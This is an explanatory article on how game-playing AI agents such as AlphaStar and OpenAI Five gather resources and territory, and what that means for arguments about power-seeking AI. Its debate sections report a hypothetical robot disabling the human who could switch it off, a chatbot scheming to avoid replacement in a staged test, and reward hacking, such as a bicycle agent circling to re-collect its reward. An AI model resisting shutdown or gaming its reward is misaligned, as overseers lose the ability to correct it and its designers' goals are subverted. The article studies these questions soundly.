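# Resource and territory control by AI agents in strategy games

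## Why game-playing agents are cited in the debate over power-seeking AI

AI companies have built programs that play complex strategy games at or near the level of the best human players, and most of these programs spend much of each game gathering resources and taking ground. AlphaStar, made by the London laboratory DeepMind, builds workers and bases in StarCraft II, a war game in which the players all act at once. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents from OpenAI, collects gold in Dota 2, where two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. CICERO, from Meta, plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, and captures supply centers, which are marked provinces that count toward victory. DeepMind's AlphaZero is an exception because it often gives pieces away in chess.

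Game-playing agents' pursuit of resources and territory has drawn attention well outside games because it seems to bear on whether a capable machine would try to acquire resources and control regardless of the purpose its makers gave it. Some researchers think it would, and cite these agents as early evidence. Others reply that animals seek power because they evolved to, and that a trained machine need not do the same.

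### Resources as a means to almost any end

The argument that advanced AI systems would seek resources goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including one to acquire resources. By drives he meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The standard illustration is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro explained that the robot needs computers to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to get more of both, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks.

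The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the vocabulary that most later writers use. A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake. *Instrumental value* is the value something has to an agent only because it helps reach a final goal. A *convergent instrumental goal* is a means, such as getting resources, that would help agents with many different final goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that several such means exist and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, though nobody has a drive to do it.

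Bostrom argued that even an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources without limit, because it could always use more of them to check again that it had made 32. This holds only when the agent gives up almost nothing to acquire them. Bostrom added that agents competing with others of similar power may find it not worth using their present resources to get more. That qualification applies to every strategy game between well-matched players.

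### The evolutionary objection

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is the best-known statement of the opposing view. Zador and LeCun wrote that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive for domination, "any more than horns do". In their view, it helps an agent reach goals but does not supply them. They argued that animals developed both intelligence and a survival instinct because natural selection favored both, whereas AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence does not come with a survival instinct. They also pointed out that intelligence and the drive to dominate are only loosely linked even among intelligent animals. Orangutans, for example, live largely solitary lives, and the females do not seek dominance.

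Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, answered in an online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy decision problem in which a robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The best solution includes pressing the button, though nobody has built in a survival instinct or a desire for power. LeCun did not dispute the logic, but replied that the worry applies only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines give them foolish objectives with no safeguards. He added that instrumental subgoals drive behavior much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. The behavior of trained agents could support or contradict that last claim.

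The philosopher Maarten Boudry has since raised the objection against Bostrom and Omohundro directly. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* (2026), published by Human Progress, he observed that no chess engine resists being switched off when it is about to deliver mate. Its "goal" of winning extends only to the current game, or even the current move, whereas an evolved creature carries its goals from one situation to the next. He conceded that this argument would not apply to machines bred in an unsupervised struggle for survival.

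Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, replied that some versions of the evolutionary objection fail to address the instrumental argument, which does not appeal to evolution. Carlsmith took more seriously a stronger version, which holds that it may not be very hard to train a machine out of seeking power if its designers are trying to, and that there was no such effort in evolution.

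### What makes a game agent look like a test

Chatbots are poor evidence in this dispute. When a language model schemes to avoid replacement in a staged scenario, Boudry can answer that it learned from human writing and is continuing the story as a scheming human would. An agent that learned StarCraft or chess did not evolve as humans did, and in some cases it has never seen a human move. Its designers also wrote down its reward, so anyone can check whether it was rewarded for gathering resources, which is not possible with people.

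Writers on AI risk have used game agents in this way. Carlsmith cited an OpenAI experiment in which agents playing hide-and-seek learned to take control of blocks and ramps, though they were rewarded only for seeing their opponents or staying hidden. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues cited the same experiment in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) to show that trained agents have already developed instrumental goals.

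An agent's skill also matters, because hoarding by a weak player is little evidence of how capable machines would behave. The four systems differ in skill more than the loose term "superhuman" implies.

- AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a champion chess program that was itself far beyond any human player.
- OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions in 2019.
- AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league in StarCraft II, and a rating above 99.8% of ranked players, according to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.
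- CICERO finished in the top tenth of the players in an online Diplomacy league who had played more than one game.

Dario Wünsch, a professional StarCraft player and a co-author of the AlphaStar paper, said in DeepMind's 2019 announcement of the result that the system "doesn't feel superhuman".

### How such an agent learns: a race with coins

In an invented example, two runners race along a track twelve squares long. They start side by side, each beside a pile of twenty coins. On every turn, a runner either picks up one coin or moves forward one square. A runner who holds at least two coins moves two squares instead of one. The first to cover the twelve squares wins, and the race ends.

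*Reward* is a number the training program gives the agent, and training adjusts the agent toward behavior that has produced more of it. A *win-only reward* depends only on the result of the game, and here it is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The agent's *policy* is its learned rule for choosing actions, such as "pick up two coins, then run". Its *value function* is its learned estimate of how much reward it will get from a given position.

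Suppose the opponent never takes a coin and so needs twelve turns to finish. An agent that takes two coins and then runs finishes in eight. After enough races, the agent's value function will assign a value close to 1 to being at the start with two coins, and a value close to 0 to being three squares along with none, because from there the agent can at best draw. The agent gets no reward for the coins themselves, so it has learned their instrumental value in this race from wins and losses alone.

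A *shaped reward* is a training signal that gives extra reward for intermediate events, such as gaining gold. Designers use it because a single result at the end of a long game gives a learner little information. Suppose the designer of the race adds 0.1 for each coin to the reward of 1 for winning. The best policy is then to take five coins, run for six turns and win on turn eleven, for a total of 1.5. At 0.2 a coin, the best policy is to stand at the pile for all twelve turns and lose, which earns 2.4, against 2.0 for winning with five coins. The agent would seem to a spectator to crave wealth, but the coin reward would fully explain its behavior. Real projects have used both shaped and win-or-lose rewards. *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II* (2022) describes replacing an agent's designed rewards with the win-or-lose outcome when training it against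 the game's "cheating" computer opponents.

*Self-play* means training an agent by having it play against current or past copies of itself, and it changes the effect of collecting a surplus coin. A runner can beat the opponent who ignores coins with two, three, four or five of them, so a win-only reward gives it no reason to stop at two. But the runner loses the race if it collects a third coin while playing a copy that stops at two and finishes in eight turns.

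*Imitation learning* means training an agent to reproduce the moves in human game records. If human players tend to collect coins because people like coins, the agent will collect them too, and its habit is then evidence about people. AlphaStar and CICERO both learned from human games, which weakens the claim that they have no evolutionary history, because they inherited some indirectly from the players they imitated.

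Researchers can inspect an agent's reward but not its final goal, and the two can differ. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, described an agent that other researchers had trained to open chests with keys. When placed in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Collecting keys, which had been useful during training, had apparently become a goal in its own right.

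### Three claims that need different evidence

People who cite game agents may be making any of three claims. Claim (a) is that a machine can learn to acquire resources without an evolved drive to do so. A single case would establish this, provided that the agent was not rewarded for acquiring them and did not copy the behavior from people. LeCun already grants most of this claim in his reply to Russell, since he allows for weak instrumental subgoals, which evolution did not supply.

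Claim (b), the convergence thesis proper, is that agents learn to acquire resources under almost any final goal. No single game can establish this. AlphaStar, OpenAI Five, CICERO and AlphaZero play very different games, but all have the same kind of goal, which is to beat opponents. The main support for claim (b) has come from mathematics. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proves that in a wide class of environments the best policies for randomly drawn rewards tend to move toward states with more power.

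Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modeled a universe divided into regions, with an agent that doesn't care what happens in one of them. In their model, extra resources never remove an option. The agent therefore loses nothing by stripping that region of resources, as long as doing so yields at least as much as it uses, and it gains whenever its best plan for the other regions needs those resources. The result depends heavily on the condition about yield, because gathering a resource can use up another, as in the race above, where collecting a third coin takes a turn.

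Philosophers who have examined the thesis are less sure of it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found "at least an element of truth" in it but doubted how much it predicts, because in many situations nobody can say which option gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. Tarsney argued that the thesis predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also considered agents whose desires are drawn at random, and found biases toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping one's present desires. Tarsney reads Gallow as concluding that power-seeking is not among the goals that converge.

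Claim (c), that agents acquire more than the task needs, matters most for the fear of AI takeover. It is also the hardest to test, because it requires knowing how much would have been enough. Two coins are enough in the race, but nobody can work out the exact amount in StarCraft II. Thorstad similarly distinguished between finding power useful, pursuing it, and pursuing it to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent trained only to win has no such competing concerns, so it may acquire more in a game than a machine with a fuller set of goals would.

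Skeptics object that all of this evidence comes from games that are won partly by acquiring resources and territory. DeepMind (2019) itself wrote that a StarCraft player must manage an economy to win. An agent that gathers and conquers in such a game may have learned the rules well and nothing more general.

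## AlphaStar: workers, expansions and map control in StarCraft II

Wealth is not part of the victory condition in StarCraft II, although the game seems to support the skeptics because a player cannot win without an economy. A player who loses all their buildings loses the game, however many minerals they have left. Resources and territory matter only because they help a player destroy the opponent's buildings and protect their own. How much to gather is therefore a strategic choice, and AlphaStar chose differently from professional players.

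### The economy of a base

The main resource is minerals. Blizzard's official guide, *StarCraft II*, calls collecting resources efficiently "the first and most important step" in building an army. Each site suitable for a base normally has eight mineral patches. A worker walks to a patch, mines for a few seconds and carries five minerals back to the base. Only one worker can mine a patch at a time, but a second can use it while the first is walking, so 16 workers on eight patches all mine at their full rate, while a seventeenth has to look for gaps between the others.

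Players have measured that, at the game's "Normal" speed, each of the first 16 workers at a base brings in about 42 minerals a minute. Together, 24 workers bring in about 816, so the last eight add only 18 each on average. Competitive games run at "Faster", which is 1.4 times as quick according to the *Game Speed* page of Liquipedia, the players' wiki. In real time, each of the first 16 workers therefore brings in about 59 minerals a minute, and each of the next eight about 25. Workers beyond the twenty-fourth add almost nothing. Building more than 16 is called *worker oversaturation*, and the game displays a count above each base that turns red at the seventeenth worker.

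*Maximising Income* (Clapton, Boulderstone and Meredith, 2011), a paper by three physics students at the University of Leicester, also found that income levels off at about 24 workers. After accounting for the cost of the workers, the students put the best number at 19. However, they weighed that cost against only one minute of mining, which understates the value of a worker that survives and keeps earning.

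The Protoss, one of the game's three races, use workers called Probes. A Probe costs 50 minerals and takes about 12 seconds to build. An *expansion*, a further base at a new resource site, starts with a Nexus, a building that costs 400 minerals and takes a little over a minute to finish. A new base raises mineral income only if the player has more workers than the existing mineral patches can use at full rate, so 48 workers mine as many minerals on three bases as on four. Expansions also provide more gas, the game's second resource, and players eventually need new bases because old patches run out.

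Both kinds of growth carry risks. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan, who wrote about AlphaStar's matches in early 2019, noted that players who expand earlier are more exposed to attack. Workers count toward the same supply limit as soldiers, so in a long game each surplus worker uses supply that could have gone to a fighting unit.

### Nothing for minerals

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, then improved through reinforcement learning. At the end of each game, the version that Vinyals and colleagues described in Nature received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It received nothing for minerals, workers or bases. The only other rewards were for following build orders and unit choices sampled from human games, and each was active only a quarter of the time.

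The designers also left out a *discount*, a factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a discount shrank the reward by 5% for every minute of play. A win after five minutes would be worth 0.77 and a win after twenty minutes 0.36, so the agent would have a reason to attack early even if a slower plan won more often. Without a discount, both wins are worth 1, so AlphaStar could spend ten minutes building an economy without reducing its reward, as long as this did not lower its chance of winning.

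AlphaStar trained against other agents in what DeepMind called a league. Twelve agents trained at once for 44 days, and the program periodically froze a copy of one and added it to the pool of opponents, which grew to almost 900. Three of the twelve were *main agents*, one for each race, whose task was to beat everyone. The other nine were *exploiters*. Some played only against the main agents to find their weaknesses, while the rest looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

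A main agent played half its games against opponents picked by a rule that favored difficult ones. The probability of picking an opponent was proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p is a number that the designers set. With p at 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats nine times in ten gets 0.01, so the agent would meet the harder opponent 25 times as often. This is likely to affect the agent's economy, because a plan that collects the most resources but loses to one kind of raid will keep meeting agents that use that raid.

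The January 2019 version trained differently, in a 14-day league that played only Protoss against Protoss. DeepMind's announcement that month, *AlphaStar* (2019), also describes "additional internal motivations" for individual agents, such as an objective to win while building more of a particular unit. DeepMind did not mention an incentive to build workers. But the published evidence does not show that an agent rewarded only for winning learned to overbuild its economy, because the reports of surplus workers come from the January version and the pure win-or-lose reward belongs to the version in Nature.

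### The matches

In December 2018, the early version played two private five-game series. On December 12 it beat Dario Wünsch, who plays as TLO, 5–0. Wünsch normally plays Zerg, another of the three races, but used Protoss for this series. A week later it beat Grzegorz Komincz, a Protoss specialist who plays as MaNa, by the same score. Both players faced a different agent in each game, so neither could learn an agent's habits in one game and exploit them in the next.

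DeepMind announced the results on January 24, 2019, and Komincz won one more game, played live that day, against a new agent. This agent had to move a camera around the map as people do, whereas the earlier ones could observe everything within sight of their units at once. It had also trained for only seven days. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, attributed its defeat to a blatant failure to manage its units sensibly. Komincz kept flying a few heavy units into its base, and its army did not deal with them. One viewer who studied the replay judged that AlphaStar had a much higher income than Komincz after a successful early raid, and a more valuable army.

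The version described in Nature played all three races, with a camera and a stricter limit on its actions, against anonymous opponents on the game's public server. Its final ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. In its last 30 games with each race, it won 25 with Protoss, 18 with Terran and 18 with Zerg. For comparison, Vinyals and colleagues calculated a rating of 6,334 for Wünsch from his 200 most recent matches.

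### Surplus Probes and a late second base

Early in the January league, the agents favored strategies that players call "cheesy", such as a quick rush with Photon Cannons, in which a player builds these defensive turrets beside the enemy's base. DeepMind reported that, as training went on, the agents replaced these risky strategies with others, such as "gaining economic strength by over-extending a base with more workers" and sacrificing two Oracles, a type of flying raider, to disrupt an opponent's workers.

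The same training process therefore favored a small economy at one stage and a large one at another. The opponents had changed, and the value of a worker seems to have depended on them. An agent facing rivals that cannot stop a rush does best to spend everything on the rush. Once the rivals can stop it, the agent that has invested in workers is ahead when the rush fails.

Irpan summarized AlphaStar's economic style as constantly building workers, even when this delayed its first expansion. He wrote that human players had massed workers before, but often stopped before a base reached its maximum income because each additional worker brought in less, while AlphaStar continued to the maximum. Spectators listed the surplus Probes (Protoss workers) among its questionable decisions, and one complained that new players learn early on how to put the right number of workers on a base.

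When AlphaStar built workers at the normal rate, it may simply have been copying people. Copying is a weaker explanation for its habit of building more workers than good players do, particularly since DeepMind reported that this strategy emerged during league training. Copying is still possible, because the human games it trained on included many by players well below professional level, who may have overfilled their bases through neglect. Professionals also differed about how human the agents seemed. Komincz was surprised in January by "a very human style of gameplay", while Diego Schwimer, another professional, said in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announcement of October that the later version's strategies and style were "entirely their own".

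It is harder to establish how many excess workers AlphaStar built. Neither announcement gives worker counts or the time of a first expansion, and the Nature chart of how the agents' unit choices changed over training omits workers "for clarity". The descriptions of overbuilding come from people who watched the January games. DeepMind released replays of those games and of the later games played on the public server, so a researcher could count the Probes directly.

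### Holding ground

*Map control* means being able to move safely across most of the map, which lets a player take new bases and keep the opponent from taking any, though the game doesn't reward it directly. In the games against Komincz, AlphaStar used map control mainly to attack the opposing army. It built large numbers of Stalkers, fast units that can teleport short distances, and struck from several sides until the other army was weak enough to destroy. Irpan described it controlling three groups of Stalkers at once in hit-and-run attacks. It also attacked fortified positions on high ground, which spectators considered another mistake.

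AlphaStar tried to win early with a well-timed attack rather than spread steadily across the map. This may explain why expanding late did it little harm, since the benefit of a second base builds up over time and some of its games ended before the delay could make a difference.

AlphaStar's ability to dominate the map also depended on how it saw the game. Korzekwa argued that seeing everything within its units' vision at once made it easier for AlphaStar to fight in several places, and that it used this to great effect in its five wins over Komincz. The agent that used a camera seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its forces, but it had only half as much training, so the camera may not be the whole reason. Wünsch noticed that the version described in Nature also did not always catch everything when he attacked in several places at once.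 AlphaStar seems to have spread out about as far as it could control its units, whereas an agent that valued territory for its own sake might be expected to try to take it even when it could not manage it well.

### What five extra workers are worth

The usual defense of the surplus Probes is that they protect against raids. Suppose two Protoss players each have a single base, one with 16 workers on minerals and the other with 21, and a raid kills five workers at each. The measured rates give these incomes, in minerals per real minute:

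| | Base with 16 workers | Base with 21 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Income before the raid | 941 | 1,067 |
| Income after losing five workers | 647 | 941 |
| Income lost | 294 | 126 |

The larger base loses less than half as much income as the smaller one, because its lost workers each earned 25 minerals a minute, while the five lost at the smaller base each earned 59. After the raid, the player with the larger base earns 294 more minerals a minute than the other player.

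The player with 11 workers can close that gap in about a minute by building a new Probe every 12 seconds until they have 16, but misses some 180 minerals of income in the meantime. The five replacements cost 250 minerals, the same amount that the player with 21 workers had already spent on the extra five. The protection is worth about 180 minerals for each raid of this size, plus the 126 a minute that the extra workers earned before it.

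Buying the five Probes first delays the Nexus by about 16 seconds, the time sixteen workers take to mine the 250 minerals spent on them. Once the new base is running, the five surplus workers can move there and mine at the full rate, which adds 168 minerals a minute. The 16-second delay reduces the player's income by about 45 minerals.

On these figures, the extra workers look like a good purchase, because they earn back their cost in two minutes even if no raid comes. Some measurements put the seventeenth and eighteenth workers at almost the full rate, which would shorten that time. But the arithmetic leaves out the danger in the meantime. The 250 minerals would also have covered the mineral cost of two Stalkers, and a player who is two Stalkers short when an early attack arrives may lose the game. The case for overbuilding workers depends on how well a player can defend with a smaller army.

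### Insurance, league habit or hidden mistake

Irpan leaned toward explaining the extra workers as insurance. He thought building up to the maximum gave AlphaStar some redundancy against raids and was "not an unreasonable strategy". DeepMind's account of the league fits this, since some agents were sacrificing Oracles to disrupt workers while others were adding them. But the example above suggests that insurance may not be needed to explain the extra workers, because they mine back the minerals spent on them even if no raid comes, and they are ready to move when the next base opens.

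The habit may instead have suited the league and not human opponents. Agents that train against one another can develop their own style, and if league agents raided workers more often than people do, AlphaStar would have learned to keep more spare workers than it needed against people. Poor scouting could have had the same effect, because a player who can't see which attack is coming has to prepare for all of them. By one viewer's account, the lead researcher Oriol Vinyals and Wünsch said in an interview soon after the matches that AlphaStar was worse at scouting than at other parts of the game. If AlphaStar built just as many surplus workers against people who never raided, the habit was probably a fixed response to the league.

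The least flattering explanation is that overbuilding was a mistake and AlphaStar made up for it with its control of units. Korzekwa measured how quickly each side acted during combat. Professionals usually peaked at between 200 and 350 actions a minute over a five-second stretch, and he found no clear case of one exceeding about 450. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 on six occasions, without the wasted keystrokes that inflate human figures. It peaked at nearly 500 or more in every game it won against Komincz. In one game, its Stalkers destroyed a force of Immortals, which normally beat them. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thought the question was harder to settle than many critics did.

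If he was right, the ten wins are very weak evidence of how many workers a player should build. An agent that can win fights with a smaller army can spend too much on its economy and still win, and the league would not have corrected this error as long as its other agents fought the same way. Of the three explanations, this is the hardest to dismiss for the January games.

The later version is a better test of whether superior unit control explains the extra workers, because it had less of this advantage. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and its peak rates were substantially lower than those of human players. If it still built many more workers than opponents with similar ratings, unit control would be a poor explanation. A return to normal numbers would suggest that the January version's habit depended on very fast unit control.

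None of these explanations requires workers to have been a final goal for AlphaStar. If Probes had become one, as keys apparently did for the agent that ignored the chests, AlphaStar should have kept building them at a base where more Probes added no income, and it should have been unlikely to risk the game on an early attack. Irpan described it as building up to the limit of a base's income, and a player who valued workers only for their income would also stop there. A count of Probes from the replays could overturn this reading.

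### Whether professionals copied it

Players discussed AlphaStar's surplus workers at length in early 2019, and some expected professionals to adopt the practice. At the end of 2020, a forum commenter who had followed the Global StarCraft II League (GSL), South Korea's leading tournament, reported that professionals had not done so. To the commenter's knowledge, no player in the league's 1,003 games since AlphaStar's demonstration had overbuilt workers as protection against raids. Players had overbuilt only for other reasons, such as being trapped in their base, preparing to move workers to a new one, or timing a particular attack. The commenter concluded that professionals seemed to think AlphaStar had been wrong.

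This is weak evidence because it is one person's recollection and depends on judging why a player built a worker, which a replay does not record. A player who makes extra Probes before expanding gets some protection from raids, whether or not that was the purpose. The total of 1,003 also includes all three races, while the January version played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, so the number of comparable games is much smaller. Even a perfect count would not explain why professionals avoid the strategy. It might be bad, or it might work only for a player with AlphaStar's control of its units.

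Professional players were also less strict about worker counts than the red number above the base suggests. In 2017, before AlphaStar appeared, players were already discussing a well-known Protoss player and commentator who sometimes kept 18 workers on a mineral line. A useful comparison would count how many Probes each player had when they started their second base, using only games between two Protoss players from before and after January 2019.

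## OpenAI Five: a reward that paid for gold and experience

DeepMind gave AlphaStar no reward for minerals, but OpenAI rewarded its Dota 2 agents for every piece of gold they gained. The simplest explanation of their gold collecting is therefore that they were rewarded for it, like the runner that got 0.2 for each coin. How much this explains depends on how large the gold reward was compared with the reward for winning, and on what happened in a smaller training run where OpenAI rewarded the agents only for the result of the game.

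### What gold and experience do

The two teams in Dota 2 start from bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each of a team's five players controls one *hero*, a character with its own abilities. Each base contains a large structure called the ancient, and the first team to destroy the other's ancient wins. Gold and experience, like minerals in StarCraft II, do not count toward victory.

Three paths called lanes connect the bases, and defensive towers guard the lanes. Groups of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march along the lanes and attack any enemies they meet. A hero gains experience when enemy creeps or heroes die nearby. With enough experience, it rises a level and unlocks or improves an ability. Gold buys items that make the hero stronger. Every hero receives a small, steady income, but most gold comes from killing creeps and enemy heroes and from destroying buildings.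 Only the hero that strikes the killing blow on a creep, called the *last hit*, gets the gold for it.

Gains in gold and experience build on one another. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a hero who struggles to kill one weak creep early in a game can often kill many with a single stroke by the end. Gold and experience therefore help a great deal in winning, but an agent rewarded only for the result may be slow to learn this, because OpenAI Five makes about 20,000 decisions for each hero in a typical 45-minute game.

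### The reward for each event

OpenAI wanted the agent with the best chance of winning, but it trained OpenAI Five on a shaped reward that also included things human players generally agree are good, such as gaining gold and experience. The team set the reward weights at the start of the project from its own knowledge of the game and changed them little afterward. OpenAI Five learned through self-play and did not imitate human games, so human opinion about the value of gold influenced it mainly through these weights.

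| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Gaining gold, per piece | 0.006 | The hero |
| Gaining experience, per point | 0.002 | The hero |
| Landing a last hit | −0.16 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |

OpenAI rewarded its agents for gaining territory as well as gold. Destroying the three towers that guard a lane outside and at the edge of the enemy base earned 2.25, 3 and 4.5, a total of 9.75, almost twice the reward for winning. A team received two-thirds of each tower's reward gradually, as the tower lost health, and the rest when it fell. Heroes also received a penalty for leaving the lanes that the training program had assigned them.

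Last hits, the standard way to earn gold, have a negative weight because a hero who lands one also collects the rewards for gold and experience. Berner and colleagues thought these rewards came to too much, so they subtracted 0.16 to bring the total down to about 0.4. Killing an enemy hero has a weight of −0.6 for the same reason, since such kills bring even more gold and experience.

The reward for an ordinary last hit was probably less than 0.4. According to Esports Tales' *Dota 2 7.20 update*, a guide to a version of the game on which OpenAI Five trained, players who killed one of their own side's melee creeps received 20% of its usual bounty, or 7 to 8 gold. The full bounty was therefore 35 to 40 gold, which would give OpenAI Five a reward of 0.21 to 0.24, or 0.05 to 0.08 after the 0.16 deduction. To bring the total to 0.4, the same creep would have to give at least 160 experience points,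 more than an ordinary lane creep gives.

A hero near an enemy creep also gets experience if a friendly creep kills it, so taking the last hit earns the hero only 0.05 to 0.08 more reward than letting the creep die anyway. OpenAI did reward its agents for farming, but the table's 0.006 per piece of gold overstates the reward for farming through last hits.

### Three adjustments

OpenAI then changed these raw rewards in three ways. First, it subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so a hero was rewarded only for gaining more than its opponents did on average. In its first post about the system, OpenAI (2018) explained that this was meant to keep the agents from finding "positive-sum situations", in which both teams profit. Without the subtraction, both teams could earn large rewards by leaving each other alone and gathering gold. In the coin race, two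 runners who both stood at their piles for twelve turns would earn nothing under this rule.

The second adjustment shrinks rewards as the game goes on. Heroes gather and kill more late in a game, so without a correction, training would concentrate on the late stages. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the minutes played. The reward for a piece of gold falls from 0.006 at the start to 0.0036 at minute 10 and about 0.0013 at minute 30.

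Suppose each hero on a team gathers 400 gold a minute for 30 minutes. At the full rate, that gold would give each hero a reward of 72, compared with 5 for winning. The decay reduces the 72 to about 37. If the enemy heroes each gather 360 gold a minute, a tenth less, subtracting their average leaves about 3.7, which is somewhat less than the reward for winning.

The third adjustment, *team spirit*, determines how far the heroes share their rewards. If ρ_i is what hero i earned itself and mean(ρ) is the average over its team, the hero receives

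r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τ · mean(ρ)

where τ, the team spirit, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero gathers 1,000 gold at the start of a game and so earns 6. At τ = 0 it keeps all 6 and its teammates get nothing. At τ = 0.3 it receives 4.56 and each teammate 0.36, while at τ = 1 all five receive 1.2.

OpenAI raised team spirit (τ) from 0.3 to 1 during training. It wanted the heroes to work for the team in the end, but agents early in training learn faster when each hero's reward depends on its own actions. In a separate test, agents with no team spirit improved fastest at the very beginning, but those with a value of 0.5 soon overtook them. At τ = 1, a hero gains nothing by taking gold that a teammate could have had.

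### How much gold a win is worth

At a team spirit (τ) of 1, and ignoring the enemy term, a win gives every hero a reward of 5. Each piece of gold earns 0.006, split equally among the five heroes, so each receives 0.0012. At minute 0, a win therefore gives the same reward as about 4,167 gold gathered by the team (5 / 0.0012). By minute 30, the reward for gold has decayed to 21.6% of its original value, so a win is equivalent to about 19,300 gold. At the initial team spirit of 0.3, a hero needed to gather only about 1,100 gold at minute 0 to match the reward for a win.

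Subtracting the enemy team's reward doubles the difference between winning and losing from 5 to 10, because a win adds 5 to the winners' reward and also takes 5 from the losers'.

However, OpenAI Five, unlike AlphaStar, discounted future rewards, which reduced the value of a distant win relative to immediate gold. Berner and colleagues describe the discount by its *horizon*, H, the stretch of game time over which future rewards still count substantially. A reward t seconds away keeps roughly e^(−t/H) of its value. The horizon ranged from 60 to 840 seconds. With the longest horizon, a win half an hour away is worth about 0.59 at the start of the game, the same as 490 gold collected immediately. With a horizon of 180 seconds, the win is worth less than one piece of gold.

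For much of OpenAI Five's training, the reward for winning had almost no direct effect on how it played the opening minutes. Rewards for gold, experience and buildings had to guide it until the end of the game came within its horizon. When Berner and colleagues resumed training a skilled agent with longer horizons of 6 to 12 minutes, it won more often than an agent that continued at 180 seconds.

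The weights could even favor delaying a victory. Suppose a team at minute 30 can win now or is certain to win a minute later. With the 840-second horizon, waiting lowers the value of the win by about 0.34 for each hero. If the heroes each gather about 270 more gold than their opponents in that minute, the extra gold makes up for the delay. The team would resemble the runner who stays at the pile, except that it still wins. Berner and colleagues did not report whether OpenAI Five ever delayed a win to gather gold, but an agent that did would be following its reward correctly.

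### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers have a way to pay for progress without creating such incentives. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives every state of the game a number, its *potential*, which estimates how promising the state is. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential and γ is the discount for one step. The agent earns a reward for moving to a better state and pays it back when it returns to a worse one.

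Suppose there is no discount and the potential is 0.006 for each piece of gold a hero holds. Gathering 600 gold adds 3.6 to the reward. Spending that gold subtracts 3.6, and so does ending the game with it, because the potential of a finished game must be zero. Over a full game, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential remains, which the agent cannot change. The shaping therefore changes every policy's total reward by the same amount and affects only how quickly the agent learns.

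Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form preserves the best policy. They also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Klassen's lecture slides on that work, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a short proof of the first result. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the same.

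Klassen also describes an agent that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point and collected the reward again on each lap. Potential-based shaping would have penalized riding away by as much as it rewarded riding toward the goal.

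Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* why the condition about the end of the game matters. Shaping normally adds a state's potential and then subtracts it on the next step. The last state has no next step, so a potential above zero there would leave the agent with extra reward. They add that the same is true when a designer cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps.

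Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) extended the result to games with several players, including competing ones, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. They proved that potential-based shaping does not change the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

Berner and colleagues wrote that they modeled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but that "the guarantees therein do not apply here". They did not explain why, but several reasons can be found in the table of weights. A hero keeps the reward for gold after spending or losing the gold, and that reward is not subtracted at the end of the game. The decay also makes the same amount of gold earn more reward early in the game than late. Their reward for health is closer to potential-based shaping, since a hero loses reward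 when it loses health and regains the same amount by healing, apart from the effects of decay and discount.

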